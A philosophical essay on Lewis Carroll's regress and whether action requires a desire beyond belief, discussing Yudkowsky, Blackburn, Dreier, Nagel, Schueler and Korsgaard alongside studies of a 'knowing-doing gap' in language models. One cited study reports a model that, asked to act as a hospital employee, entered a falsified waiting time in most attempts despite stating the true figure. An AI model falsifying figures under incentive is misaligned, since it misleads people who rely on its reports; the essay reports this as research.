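Yudkowsky had raised a related question the day before. *The Moral Void*, posted on 30 June 2008, addresses people who think that morality is built into the universe, independently of human beings. He asks them to imagine finding it written on a stone tablet as "Pain Is Good", and asks why they should take any notice. He then asks what they would have wished to find written there instead, and suggests that they might just do that. He also points out that most people would probably drag a child off the train tracks even if there were no moral justification for it.

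Someone could accept the inscription as a correct report of the universe's morality and be no more inclined to hurt anyone than before. Whether a reader acts on it depends on whether they already tend to follow such tablets. One commenter apparently had that tendency. They said they would treat the intuition that pain is bad as a mistake and try to follow the tablet, because that is what "morality" means, and added that if people could write their own tablets, so could a psychopath. The commenter and Yudkowsky would be reading the same words, so the words can't explain why only one of them would obey.

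Yudkowsky thinks this tendency to obey is common and dangerous. He cites a 1966 study in which the psychologist Georges Tamarin told 1,066 schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua, whose army kills everyone in Jericho, and 66% approved of what Joshua did. When Tamarin told another 168 children the same story about a Chinese general, 7% approved. The study measured the children's approval rather than what they would have done, but it illustrates how much a moral judgment can depend on who supposedly gave the orders.

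"Why should you listen?" can also be a request for a normative reason, and the action claim doesn't supply one. We can't show that people are right to ignore the tablet by pointing out that it wouldn't move them to act. Yudkowsky relies on his readers' confidence that pain is bad, which is a judgement about value.

### Language models that state one action and take another

Language model researchers use the phrase "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model can state the right action but doesn't take it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap with a game in which each button pays out at random around its own hidden average. The player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A standard method called UCB ("upper confidence bound") scores each button by adding its average payout so far to a bonus for buttons the player has rarely tried, then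 presses the button with the highest score. The bonus keeps the player from settling too soon on a button that had a lucky start.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them, and ran 64 games. The model's working identified the right button 87% of the time. When its working was correct, the model still pressed that button in only 21% of cases. In 58% it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%). When the researchers trained a small Gemma2 model on records of the UCB method being used, it played about as well as the method itself.

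*PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three buttons. A model trained as a research assistant turned correct reasoning into the correct action 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size. Both reasoned correctly in fewer than a fifth of the steps, so they had correct reasoning to act on much less often than Gemma2 did.

These are fairly small models, and Gemma2 dates from 2024. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four much stronger ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, as managers of an importer's stock over 26 simulated weeks. Each week the model had to explain what it thought was going wrong, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and then place an order. All four identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but two of them did worse overall than a simple rule that ignored the warning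 signs. During long disruptions, 34–43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly named a problem still ended with too little stock to meet demand.

Deb and Krishnan point out that the last figure needs care, because models were more likely to notice severe problems, which are also the ones most likely to empty the shelves. The figure is also hard to use here, because knowing that the port is congested isn't the same as concluding that one should place a modest order now. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed the congestion and later counted the goods stuck behind it as part of its supply. That is a mistake in reasoning from a fact to a decision, so it is closer to the Tortoise's problem than to the machine's. The same is true of some results in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), where models recommended treatments for cancer patients. In 3.1–9.1%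 of items, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its decision didn't follow it, though often the model had listed several options without settling on any.

Testing the action claim requires a model that concludes it should do one thing and then does another. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer to this. In one scenario, Dana will keep her job and her hospital will receive a bonus if average waiting times fall below thirty minutes, but the true average is thirty-eight. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently gave the true figure when asked what Dana should enter. But when told that it was Dana, the model entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

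In about one in five of the scenarios he selected for analysis, the model usually took the option it had judged wrong. He selected them partly because the model's actions in them were mixed, so this isn't an estimate of how often it misbehaves in general. The rate was about one in ten when he removed the temptation. He also asked for the judgement and the action in separate conversations, and let the model reason only before the judgement. The model may therefore have been more like a person who never thinks of two facts together than one who knowingly ignores a conclusion.

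Reasoning before acting narrows the gap, both in Reblitz-Richardson's study and elsewhere. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) examined whether models use external tools when a task requires them. Its measure was the percentage of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the percentage in which the reverse happened. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for one version of Qwen3 and 1.96 for a version that reasons at length first. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues found that reasoning also made a model's moves through a grid more consistent with its estimated beliefs and preferences. But they describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when questioned separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its chosen direction.

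Some of these failures may be slips in carrying out a long procedure. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the gap as a memory problem and notes that having an external interpreter run the model's own algorithm can avoid it. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten leading models with 47 people and found that in both groups, the values they endorsed in a questionnaire only weakly matched their choices in particular dilemmas.

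Adding the missing information to the prompt doesn't reliably help. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical tools to recover facts about a game, such as an opponent's strategy, from a model's internal activity. They call these facts the model's beliefs, but warn that philosophers may use the word differently. Acting optimally on these beliefs would have improved the model's results in about 95% of games. But when the researchers wrote the beliefs into the prompt, much as Achilles wrote premises in his notebook, the models didn't consistently play better.

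The process that connects the information to the choice does make a difference. Reblitz-Richardson compared two models built from the same Llama-3.1 weights with different further training. Meta's version was more inclined to act against its own judgement under temptation, but he detected no such effect in the version from the research institute Ai2. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, intervened more directly. Their three models chose a worse move in 34–58% of all the states they examined in a grid task, even though the researchers' tools could identify the best move from the model's internal activity. Shifting that activity along the direction the tools used to read a move's value had little consistent effect on the model's choices. Another adjustment, derived from how the activity naturally changes when one option becomes better than another, worked more reliably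 and raised one model's average score in a simulated shop from 0.358 to 0.452. A Humean could say this adjustment strengthened a desire, and an opponent could say it repaired the route from belief to action, but both would expect the same score.

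## The case that the regress supports the Humean theory

The regress supports the action claim, which is that acting requires something besides accepted premises. Some philosophers have tried to derive the Humean theory from this claim by arguing that the additional thing must be a desire.

In 1995, a hundred years after Carroll's dialogue appeared, *Mind* reprinted it with new essays on it. In one of these, "Practical Tortoise Raising", the British philosopher Simon Blackburn says that he is less concerned with how the mind moves than with how the will does. He argues that facts and reason together don't control the will, and that something else, "a brute extra", always has to be present before deliberation can end in a decision.

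### Blackburn's practical Tortoise

In Blackburn's version, Achilles tries to move the Tortoise's will by argument. The Tortoise has no trouble with conclusions this time. It grants what Achilles tells it about what would be best, and still doesn't move. An example that isn't Blackburn's own shows how such a conversation goes. Achilles wants his notebook back, and the Tortoise accepts these statements:

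- (A) The best thing I can do now is return the notebook.
- (B) Nothing prevents me from returning it.

Achilles holds out his hand, but the Tortoise keeps the notebook. So he asks it to accept two more:

- (C) It is reasonable to do what is best.
- (D) Anyone who accepts A, B and C and keeps the notebook is being unreasonable.

The Tortoise cheerfully agrees that it is being unreasonable, and writes this down in the notebook, which it still hasn't returned.

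Achilles might then try a statement about what the Tortoise wants:

- (E) I want to return the notebook.

If E is true, the Tortoise already has a desire that inclines it to return the notebook, and would have it even if nobody had written E down. If E is false, the Tortoise has only added a false statement to its list. So the extra element a Humean has in mind is the desire itself, which nobody can write in a notebook, rather than a belief about one's desires.

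The Humean argument runs roughly like this:

1. In deliberation, facts and principles of reason affect what a person does only through the judgements she accepts.
2. A person could accept any number of such judgements and still not act.
3. Deliberation does sometimes lead people to act.
4. So when it does, something besides accepted judgements is at work.
5. Only a desire could be this extra thing.
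6. So deliberation leads to action only with the help of a desire.

The first four statements form an argument for the action claim. Statement 5 is the premise needed to make it an argument for the Humean theory.

Statement 2 is delicate for Blackburn because he is an expressivist about value. Whiting (2011), reviewing Blackburn's *Practical Tortoise Raising and Other Philosophical Essays*, explains that expressivists think someone who says "torture is wrong" expresses her feelings about torture. Blackburn had come to accept that such sentences can be true, but he still wanted to explain them by what people are doing when they say them. If A expresses a favourable attitude towards returning the notebook, the Tortoise can't sincerely say A and be completely unmoved.

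A Humean can read A in two ways. If A reports a fact, the Tortoise can accept it and keep the notebook. If A expresses an attitude, the judgement already includes the extra element needed to move the Tortoise, so it was never just a belief. On either reading, no belief moves the Tortoise by itself. But this overlooks a third reading, on which A reports a fact and believing that fact is enough to incline people to act. Describing a Tortoise who has no such inclination doesn't rule out this reading, because an internalist will deny that such a Tortoise sincerely accepts A.

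### Whether the extra has to be a desire

Statement 5 seems natural to anyone who divides the mind, as Hume often did, into reason and the passions. If reason can't supply the extra element, a passion must. On this view, a creature with only reason wouldn't act at all.

Pimentel (2003), in *O desafio da tartaruga humeana* ("The challenge of the Humean tortoise"), thinks Blackburn's Tortoise doesn't fit neatly into either side of the modern debate, though it is closer to the Humeans. Many modern Humeans say that a person's desires give her reasons to act, and challenge their opponents to find reasons that don't depend on desires. Pimentel sees the Tortoise as returning to Hume's own position, that only passions, and no reasons of any kind, can move a human being. That makes the challenge harder to meet, because showing that there are reasons independent of desire is no longer enough.

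The trouble with statement 5 is that many things outside reason's control aren't desires, such as a person's tendency to reason by modus ponens and many habits. We can therefore say that reason didn't supply the extra without saying what kind of thing it is.

*La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* sides with the Tortoise on both the logical and the practical regress. It argues that no norm of reasoning or conduct can by itself move the mind, and describes this conclusion as Humean. But it says that "the brute force of belief" can move the mind. This is Humean in a good sense, since Hume thought that people expect bread to nourish them because of custom, not argument. But it is not the Humean theory of motivation, which also requires a desire.

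So a person can agree with Hume that reasoning alone doesn't make people act, but disagree that a desire must also be present. The regress is a good argument for the first claim. To show that a desire is necessary, a Humean has to show that nothing else would make the Tortoise return the notebook.

### Dreier's argument about means and ends

James Dreier's "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997) describes a case where giving someone the right desires isn't enough to make them act on what they believe. It should be enough if what must be added to belief to produce action is always a desire.

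Lee (2025) gives an example of the sort of person Dreier has in mind. Nora, as we can call her, intends to visit Venice and believes that she can't do so without buying a ticket, but she doesn't intend to buy one. Let's suppose that she has plenty of money, has nothing against trains and really wants to see Venice, but isn't inclined to do anything about it.

Nora seems to be breaking a rule. In Dreier's wording, which Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, quotes, the rule says that if you desire one thing and believe that you will get it by doing another, you ought to do the other. Dreier calls this the means/ends rule. A Humean who wants to explain Nora's failure by a missing desire might suggest that she doesn't care about following the rule. So we give her that desire too:

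1. Nora wants to visit Venice and believes that buying a ticket will get her there. She isn't moved to buy one.
2. We give her a desire to follow the means/ends rule.
3. She believes that by buying a ticket she would be following the rule. So she now has two desires that a ticket would satisfy.
4. But to be moved by the new desire, she would have to be inclined to take the means to what she wants, which is exactly what she isn't. She still doesn't buy a ticket.

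We could also give her a desire to act on her desire to follow the rule, but she would fail to act on that one too. Dreier calls this the Tortoise argument. Jollimore points out that a person in this position needs to be *motivated* as the rule requires, and that acknowledging the rule is not what matters.

Taken literally, the rule is too strong, because people shouldn't do everything that would get them something they want. In *What's Special About Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) imagines a hiker who has run out of water in the desert and longs for a cold ale. The Devil offers him one in exchange for his child's soul. Hubin suggests that the hiker may have some reason to accept, but one so outweighed by other reasons that it would be odd to mention. Or he may have no reason at all, because he doesn't want an ale on those terms. Hubin finds the second answer more natural in another case, where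 a man longs for his estranged brother's respect and a surgeon offers to produce it by operating on the brother's brain. The man can reasonably reply that he doesn't want to be respected that way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* also distinguishes between what a person has reason to intend and whether her attitudes fit together. Nora's don't, and she could make them fit by giving up on Venice. Despite these qualifications, Dreier's argument still applies if Nora wants to go to Venice by train on a ticket she has paid for, has no stronger reason to stay at home, and isn't going to change her mind.

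### Why Dreier treats this rule differently from moral rules

Paul has found a wallet. He knows that returning it would be right but doesn't care about doing what is right. Giving him a desire to do what is right would be enough to incline him to return the wallet, as long as he takes the means to what he wants.

Dreier uses this difference to explain why the means/ends rule has a status that moral rules lack. Since Kant, philosophers have called a requirement hypothetical if it applies to someone because of what she wants, and categorical if it applies whatever she wants. Humeans doubt that moral rules are categorical. They think Paul has a reason to return the wallet only if doing so would serve something he cares about. The means/ends rule can't depend on a desire in the same way. If Nora had to want to follow it before it applied to her, she would already need the rule for that desire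 to give her a reason to act. Dreier concludes that a person can't have reasons to act at all unless this rule applies to her, whereas Paul can ignore morality and still have a reason to catch his train.

This is a strong argument that the rule is special, but a weaker one that only a desire could move Paul. It shows that adding a desire would be *enough* to get him to return the wallet, provided he has the disposition Nora lacks. He might also return it if we gave him a disposition to do whatever he judges to be right, like most people's disposition to take the means to their ends. Dreier's comparison doesn't show that this disposition would have to be a desire, or that nobody has it.

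Jollimore's comparison with belief also raises a doubt about the status of moral reasons. Carroll's Tortoise is to modus ponens what Nora is to the means/ends rule. But a person can follow modus ponens perfectly and still refuse to believe what scientific evidence supports. Jollimore thinks it would be an exaggeration to call this refusal irrational, though we might well call it unreasonable. He suggests that we could say the same of someone who ignores moral reasons. Few people would conclude from this that scientific evidence gives nobody a reason to believe anything. So even if moral rules lack the special status of the means/ends rule, they may still give people reasons.

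Dreier's argument also depends on Nora failing to take the means to any of her ends. Suppose she takes the means to her ends at work and fails only with holidays. Then a desire to follow the rule could help, because she could act on it by asking a colleague to stand over her until she buys the ticket. Harry's coach helped him in much the same way. But the new desire would help only if Nora could already act on some of her desires, and another desire couldn't give her that ability.

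### A source of movement that is neither belief nor desire

Dreier's argument is awkward for Humeans. Nora has the belief and the desire that together are supposed to produce action, but she still doesn't act. She lacks a disposition to take the means to what she wants, and we have seen that an extra desire can't replace it. So a Humean seems to have admitted that people need at least one thing to act that is neither a belief nor a desire.

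The American philosopher Peter Railton reached a related conclusion in two papers. "On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action" (1997), published in the same volume as Dreier's paper, also uses Carroll's regress to explain the authority of means-end reasoning. If a person needed a further end to care about the means to her ends, she would need another to care about the means to that one, and so on. So having an end must already involve some readiness to favour what would achieve it.

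Railton's "How to Engage Reason" (2004) takes up the wider problem of how reasons guide people. Suppose, as Christine Korsgaard holds, that a person is guided by a reason only if she recognises it as a reason and this recognition moves her. Then Nora's desire and belief can't guide her until she judges that they give her a reason to buy a ticket. But if that judgement can guide her only after she has judged that she has a reason to act on it, she will need an endless series of judgements before she can act. Railton answers that at some point a person must respond to a reason without first making another judgement about it. She must be disposed to respond to some things as reasons before her judgements about reasons can affect what she does.

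This resembles Ryle's point about the pupil, and it makes it harder to argue that a desire fills the gap. Railton's problem arises for belief as well as action, since a person who had to judge that she should respond to evidence before responding to it would never come to believe anything. If people can respond to evidence without wanting to, a readiness to respond to reasons isn't always a desire.

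### What a Humean can reply

The most likely Humean reply is that Dreier's argument doesn't contradict the theory. The theory says that people always need a desire to act, not that a belief and a desire are all they need. If they also need a disposition to take the means to their ends, it doesn't follow that they can act without a desire. If Nora had this disposition but no ends, she would still stay at home.

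I think this reply works, but it also reduces what the regress can do for the Humean. Hubin's 1999 paper helps to show why. It concerns reasons for acting rather than what moves people, and it divides the Humean account of reasons into two parts:

- Reasons pass from ends to means, so that anyone with a reason to pursue an end has a reason to take the means to it.
- A person's reasons come, in the end, from what she wants or cares about.

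Neither part implies the other. Someone who thinks that morality gives people reasons regardless of what they want can still accept that these reasons pass from ends to means. Hubin regards the first part, properly understood, as close to undeniable. Humeans and their opponents disagree about the second. Dreier's regress supports something like the first, since it concerns how people get from ends to means. It doesn't show where ends come from, or whether a belief could supply one.

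A Humean might also say that the disposition is part of having a desire. On Michael Smith's account of desire, if nothing inclines Nora to do anything about Venice, then she doesn't want to go there, whatever she says about the canals. Her case would be impossible as described, and Humeans wouldn't need to add anything to beliefs and desires to explain why other people buy tickets.

But if every failure to take the means proved that a person didn't want the end, nobody could ever break the means/ends rule. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares such an unbreakable rule to the king in *The Little Prince*, who likes to be obeyed and so commands only what will happen anyway. Some economists have faced this problem because they define a person's preferences as whatever she chooses, or would choose.

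Hubin rejects that definition, partly because choices alone don't reveal what people want. He imagines a man at a spa who pays a dollar to enter each room, going from the hot tub to the sauna, then to the pool, and then back to the hot tub. The man may just like variety, but his payments look like those of someone with circular preferences, who can be charged again and again for returning to where he started.

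A more careful Humean can say that wanting something involves a general tendency to take the means to it, even if that tendency sometimes fails. On this view, someone who forgets to buy her ticket still wants to go to Venice, but someone who never takes the means to anything has no desires. This is plausible, but it is very close to what an internalist says about moral judgement. So the Humean needs some other reason to say that desires include a tendency to act and that no belief does.

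*Against All Reason* defends a Humean position by refusing to make an exception for the means/ends rule. It argues that if we accept one norm of reason that doesn't depend on desire, we have no principled ground for rejecting others, perhaps including moral norms. It finds no version of the rule that we could reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also break. It concludes that there is no general norm of this kind, and that each desire for an end brings its own requirement to pursue the means. Nora ought to buy a ticket because she wants to go to Venice, not because of a rule that covers everybody's ends. This gives Humeans an answer about why she ought to buy it, but she could accept the answer and still not buy it.

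Brunero (2005) rejects both Dreier's and Railton's accounts of the connection with Carroll. On his view, the threat of a regress shows that being rational about means and ends involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. Humeans may want to call this commitment a desire, but it can't work like Nora's desire to visit Venice. If it were one more end to which she must find and take the means, she would be back where she was after step 2.

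### The comparison with the 2008 post

Yudkowsky's machine beside the railway line is more like Nora than like Blackburn's Tortoise. Telling the machine that it is fuzzle to act on fuzzle plans didn't help, because labeling a plan "fuzzle" had already failed to move its arm. Nora's desire to follow the means/ends rule fails in the same way, because it is another desire and she doesn't act on her desires.

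The exceptions also match. A mind that already rewrote its own source code could install the missing dynamic, and if Nora takes the means to her ends at work, she can arrange to do so on holiday too. The main difference is that fuzzle is a label in the machine's beliefs, whereas Nora has real desires. This makes Dreier's result more surprising, because desires are supposed to be what moves people.

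Yudkowsky and Blackburn both conclude that accepted judgements alone don't settle what anyone does. But Blackburn set inference aside and wrote about the will, while Yudkowsky says that inference and action each require a dynamic, and doesn't call either dynamic a desire. The Humean theory has to treat the two differently, because it allows beliefs to produce other beliefs without a desire, but not to produce actions without one. Someone could call only the dynamic for action a desire, but nothing in the post's argument requires this.

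In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky recommends Carroll's dialogue, quotes Hofstadter and lists two of his own earlier posts as background, but doesn't mention Blackburn, Dreier or Railton. This isn't strong evidence that he hadn't read them, since people often leave sources out of blog posts. He didn't need their work to reach his conclusion, though. Someone thinking about how to build a machine could easily get from Hofstadter's answer about inference to the same answer about action.

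## The case that the regress does not support the Humean theory

Blackburn's Tortoise grants every judgement about what would be best and stays where it is, and Humeans conclude that it needs a desire. Carroll's Tortoise grants every premise and never believes Z, but few people conclude that it needs a desire to believe Z. Several philosophers think the two cases should be explained in the same way. If people can infer Z from A and B without a desire, perhaps they can also act on a judgement without one.

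### Nagel's parallel

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel compared the two steps in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), long before Blackburn's Tortoise appeared. He wanted to show that other people's interests give everyone a reason to act, even people who don't care about others. He had to answer the Humean theory because it implies that a belief about someone else's pain won't move a person who has no suitable desire.

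Nagel begins his chapter on desires by conceding that whenever people act for a reason, we can say that they have a desire. But he distinguishes desires that simply arise, such as hunger, from desires that people have for a reason, which he calls motivated. Philippa Foot, who admired the argument, gave the example of a man who isn't hungry now but goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. We can say that he wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but Nagel thinks we can say so only because the thought of tomorrow got him to the shop. The desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of his acting for that reason. Since we can infer the desire from the fact that he acted for that reason, its presence doesn't show that it helped to move him.

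Nagel saw the same pattern in logic. We can lay the two cases side by side:

| | Inferring | Acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. What happens | A woman believes P and "if P then Q", and comes to believe Q | A man believes he will be hungry tomorrow unless he shops today, and goes shopping |
| 2. What we can add | She believes that modus ponens is a good rule | He wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow |
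| 3. Whether the addition explains the step | It need not | It need not |
| 4. What explains the addition | Whatever explains why she infers Q | Whatever explains why he goes shopping |

The regress supports the third row for inference, because a belief about modus ponens would only be one more premise. Nagel therefore held that something besides belief, namely reason, takes people from some beliefs to others. Likewise, he held that "something besides desire" explains how reasons work in action. Piper quotes this phrase in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*.

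This blocks a quick argument for the Humean theory. A desire is present whenever people act for a reason, but it doesn't follow that a desire always helps to move them. If it did, we could argue equally well that a belief about modus ponens always helps people to reason by it.

### Whether the desire does any work

Nagel's admirers often thought he had shown more than this. John McDowell held that a person's view of the facts can by itself explain why they act, and Jonathan Dancy later denied that desires play any part in causing action.

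Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, thinks they were relying on a bad argument, which he compares with one about parents. If John is a son, it follows from the meaning of the word that he has or has had parents, but nobody would infer that his parents had nothing to do with producing him. Similarly, if the fact that the man acted on his belief about tomorrow entails that he had a desire, the desire may still have helped to cause his trip. Perhaps acting on a belief involves more than Nagel supposed, including being moved by a desire.

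Pigden is right that a connection between concepts can't show that a desire does nothing. But we used the regress, not such a connection, to establish the third row for inference. So we have to ask whether a similar regress would show that the shopper's desire does nothing.

The regress would count against the Humean if the shopper's desire were a general one to take the means to his ends. Dreier's argument showed that a person who lacks the disposition to take means can't get it from such a desire. But the shopper wants something particular, which is not to be hungry tomorrow. This desire corresponds to P in the woman's inference, not to modus ponens. She can't infer Q without P, even though P isn't what takes her to Q. A Humean can accept that something besides desire takes the man from his end to the shop, and still say that he has this end only because of a desire.

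The parallel shows that the regress concerns how people get from their starting points to a belief or an action. The regress leaves open whether one of those starting points must be a desire, so the parallel doesn't refute the Humean theory.

Piper asks what Nagel thinks moves people when a desire doesn't. Nagel writes that "considerations" can, which could mean either the propositions a person considers or her considering them. The second reading is better because her considering them is an event and can have effects. Propositions are abstract, and it is hard to see how they could cause an action at one time and place and not another. The second reading also fits the distinction Yudkowsky later drew between dynamics and the data they work on.

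Nagel also says that certain general desires embody our acceptance of the principles of practical reason. Piper objects that this concedes too much to the Humean, since those desires would then be among the causes of what people do. But Nagel says that the element besides desire *explains* these desires, so he can treat them as a result of how a person reasons, like the woman's belief in modus ponens.

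### Mrs. Ganderhoot at the kerb

In July 1995 G. F. Schueler read a practical version of Carroll's dialogue to a conference on Achilles and the Tortoise in Glasgow. In his story he is about to cross a busy street on his way to the library when old Mrs. Ganderhoot, who has been standing on the corner in the rain for some time, points out several facts about her situation. He sincerely accepts them all and steps off the kerb without her. She then gets him to agree to three more statements, which amount to these:

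- Other things being equal, he morally ought to help her across.
- Since no moral reason counts against it, morality requires him to help her.
- Since no other reason counts against it either, he ought, all things considered, to help her.

Each time, he returns to the kerb, agrees with her, and sets off again between the motorcycles or the motor homes. Mrs. Ganderhoot records her victories on a pad in waterproof ink. After the last one, he sprints across the road and leaves her there.

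Schueler asks what the three statements add to her case. They could be useful to someone who hadn't noticed that the facts were reasons to help, just as Achilles' C could help a reader who hadn't noticed that Z follows from A and B. But A and B already entail Z, so C doesn't make the argument stronger. Schueler says the same about "ought". In the *Introduction* to a collection on practical reason, Cullity and Gaut (1997) note that many people take remarks about what one ought to do as remarks about reasons. If this is right, then when she says "you ought to help me", she tells Schueler that he has a reason to help, and the reason is her situation.

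The alternative leads to a regress. Suppose that the facts give him a reason to help, and that this is the only thing that makes it true that he ought to. Call the judgement that he ought to help O₁, and suppose that O₁ is a further reason:

1. A complete list of his reasons must then include both the facts and O₁.
2. The longer list supports another judgement, O₂, that in view of the facts and O₁ he ought to help.
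3. O₂ stands to the longer list as O₁ stood to the facts, so it is a further reason too.
4. The list must then include O₂, which makes O₃ true, and so on.

If the fact that a reason is a good one counted as a further reason, no list of a person's reasons would ever be complete. If every entry also added the same weight, a small reason to do something would become infinitely strong. The weights could shrink like the distances in Zeno's race, so that their total stayed finite, but it would still be odd if an old woman's case for help got stronger each time someone remarked that it was a good one.

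We do sometimes act on an "ought" alone. If a friend rings and says only that you ought to leave the house at once, you have good reason to leave, because she presumably knows something you don't, such as that the house is on fire. Her judgement is evidence that there is a reason to leave. Once you can smell the smoke yourself, her judgement gives you no additional reason.

Schueler's argument implies that the growing list in the practical Tortoise's notebook adds no support for the view that action requires a desire. When Achilles adds that it is reasonable to do what is best, and that the Tortoise is being unreasonable, he isn't giving it more reasons to return his notebook. A Tortoise that still doesn't move after ten such statements has therefore resisted only the reasons it had at the start. Its behaviour does still support the action claim, since accepting the statements didn't make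 it act.

### "Ought" in belief and in action

Moral philosophers have long found "ought" puzzling because it seems both to state a fact and to guide action. Schueler thinks that any puzzle here isn't specific to morality or even to action, since people use "ought" in the same sense about beliefs, hopes and fears. For example, you ought to doubt that your car will make it into town, given the noise from the engine. We also explain people's beliefs by the evidence they have. A coach expects his team to win few games because he knows that the schedule is hard and several of his best players are injured. Nobody asks which desire led him from this evidence to his expectation.

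Belief and action also fail in similar ways. Someone may see that the evidence ruins her favourite theory and still be unable to accept what it implies, much as Schueler's walker sees that he ought to help but runs instead. Schueler concludes that how an "ought" judgement gets people to act is no more mysterious than how it gets them to believe. He thinks the same kind of answer works for both; if it doesn't, both are equally difficult to explain.

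A Humean will reply that the cases differ in direction of fit. The coach's evidence and his expectation are both beliefs, which are supposed to match the world, so when he moves from one to the other he is still trying to believe what is true. Helping Mrs. Ganderhoot across the road changes the world, and a Humean holds that only a desire, a state that the world is supposed to fit, could produce that change.

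This is a real difference, but it doesn't quite separate belief from action. Suppose the woman with the ruined theory judges that she ought to give it up, and after a bad night does so because of that judgement. Her mind has changed to match her judgement about what to believe. If only a desire can bring about such a change, she needed one to give up the theory. If she didn't need one, the Humean has to explain why a similar judgement about crossing the road can't lead someone to cross without a desire.

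The Humean can answer that this is an unusual way to change one's mind. The coach went straight from the injuries to his gloomy expectation, without first judging that he ought to be gloomy. The corresponding practical case is a kind man who sees Mrs. Ganderhoot in the rain and takes her arm without thinking about what he ought to do. The Humean has a good argument here, because a callous man can see the same rain and the same old woman, make no mistake about either, and walk on. We would naturally say that the two men care about different things, whereas two coaches who disagree about the season usually have different evidence or judge it differently.

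But the example of the kind man and the callous man would work just as well if Carroll had never written his dialogue. The Humean appeals to how people differ and to what beliefs and desires are for. These may be good reasons to accept the theory, but they don't come from the regress.

### Korsgaard on taking the means

Most philosophers think that practical reason at least requires people to take the means to their ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008; first published in 1997 in a collection edited by Cullity and Gaut), Christine Korsgaard asks where this requirement gets its authority. She argues that rationalists can't explain how it *motivates* anyone, and that empiricists, including Hume, can't explain how it *guides* anyone.

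Korsgaard's objection to the rationalists is close to Carroll's. Suppose the instrumental principle is a truth people can know, and Nora, who wants to visit Venice but won't buy a ticket, comes to believe it. She now knows that she ought to take the means to her ends, but she still has to apply this knowledge. *Constructivism and particularism* quotes Korsgaard's comparison with a map. A person who can't use a map won't learn how from a second map, or from little flags that mark the good routes on the first. Nora's new belief is like one of those flags, since it only marks buying a ticket as the right thing to do.

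The remaining option seems to be a desire. Finlay (2008), in *Motivation to the Means*, sets out three ways in which a Humean might explain why a thirsty person puts coins in a vending machine:

- People's minds work in such a way that wanting a drink, and believing that coins will get one, moves them to insert the coins.
- The same want and belief produce a new desire to insert the coins, and this desire moves them.
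- People have a standing desire to take the means to whatever they want, perhaps because natural selection favoured creatures with such a desire.

Dreier's regress is a problem for the last of these, but Nagel and Korsgaard raise a different problem that affects all three. Imagine a man whose thirst regularly moves him to put coins in a parking meter, although he knows it doesn't sell drinks. We could tell the same three stories about him. Perhaps his mind works that way, or his thirst produces a desire to feed the meter, or he has a standing desire to do useless things when he is thirsty. None of this would make his behaviour reasonable. So when the vending-machine customer acts reasonably, the explanation can't be only that some of his mental states cause others. Nagel and Korsgaard think that rational people take the means to their ends because they recognise that it makes sense to do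 so.

Finlay thinks a Humean can answer without adding another desire. He starts from Hume's remark that greed restrains itself "upon the least reflection", since people satisfy it better by restraining it than by indulging it freely. Greed changes direction without a second passion to control it. On Finlay's account of desire, to want a drink is partly to be engaged in mental activity that aims at getting one, so being moved towards what one believes to be the means is part of the wanting. Nothing else is needed to connect wanting the drink with being moved to insert the coins. The man at the parking meter isn't following a different but equally good rule, because whatever makes him feed the meter isn't activity aimed at a drink.

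This is a good defence of the Humean theory against Nagel and Korsgaard. But it works by denying that people need a further desire to get from ends to means, just as the solution to Carroll's puzzle denies that they need a further premise to get from A and B to Z. In each case, taking the step is part of how a mind uses the desires or premises it already has. Finlay and Nagel can agree on that and still disagree about whether a belief could ever do what Finlay says a desire does.

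Korsgaard's own answer goes much further. She grounds the authority of the principle in a person's autonomy, her capacity to govern herself, and argues that no one is required to take the means to her ends unless there are also ends she is required to have. This reverses Dreier's view, on which the rule about means has a status that moral rules lack. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, explains that her claim is tempting because people don't seem to be under any real requirement to take the means to things they merely happen to desire. A passing wish to see Venice doesn't oblige Nora to buy a ticket. But that may be just because she hasn't decided to go, so we don't yet need required ends to explain it. The map shows only that knowing a principle is different from using it, and Korsgaard needs other arguments to show that some ends are required.

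### Extending the Humean model to logic

Schueler hoped that belief would make action look less mysterious. Logical expressivists use the similarity in the opposite direction. They think that even reasoning by modus ponens depends on something like a desire, so Carroll's Tortoise needs the same treatment that the Humean prescribes for Blackburn's. Their argument resembles the one from internalism and the Humean theory to the conclusion that moral judgements aren't simply beliefs:

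1. Someone who knows modus ponens is disposed to reason by it.
2. No belief could give her this disposition, because the Tortoise could add any belief to its list and still not infer Z.
3. So knowing modus ponens isn't a belief. It is a favourable attitude towards drawing conclusions of that kind.

If this is right, the missing premise of the Humean argument, that only a desire could take a person from her beliefs to an action, looks less arbitrary, because something similar is true of inference.

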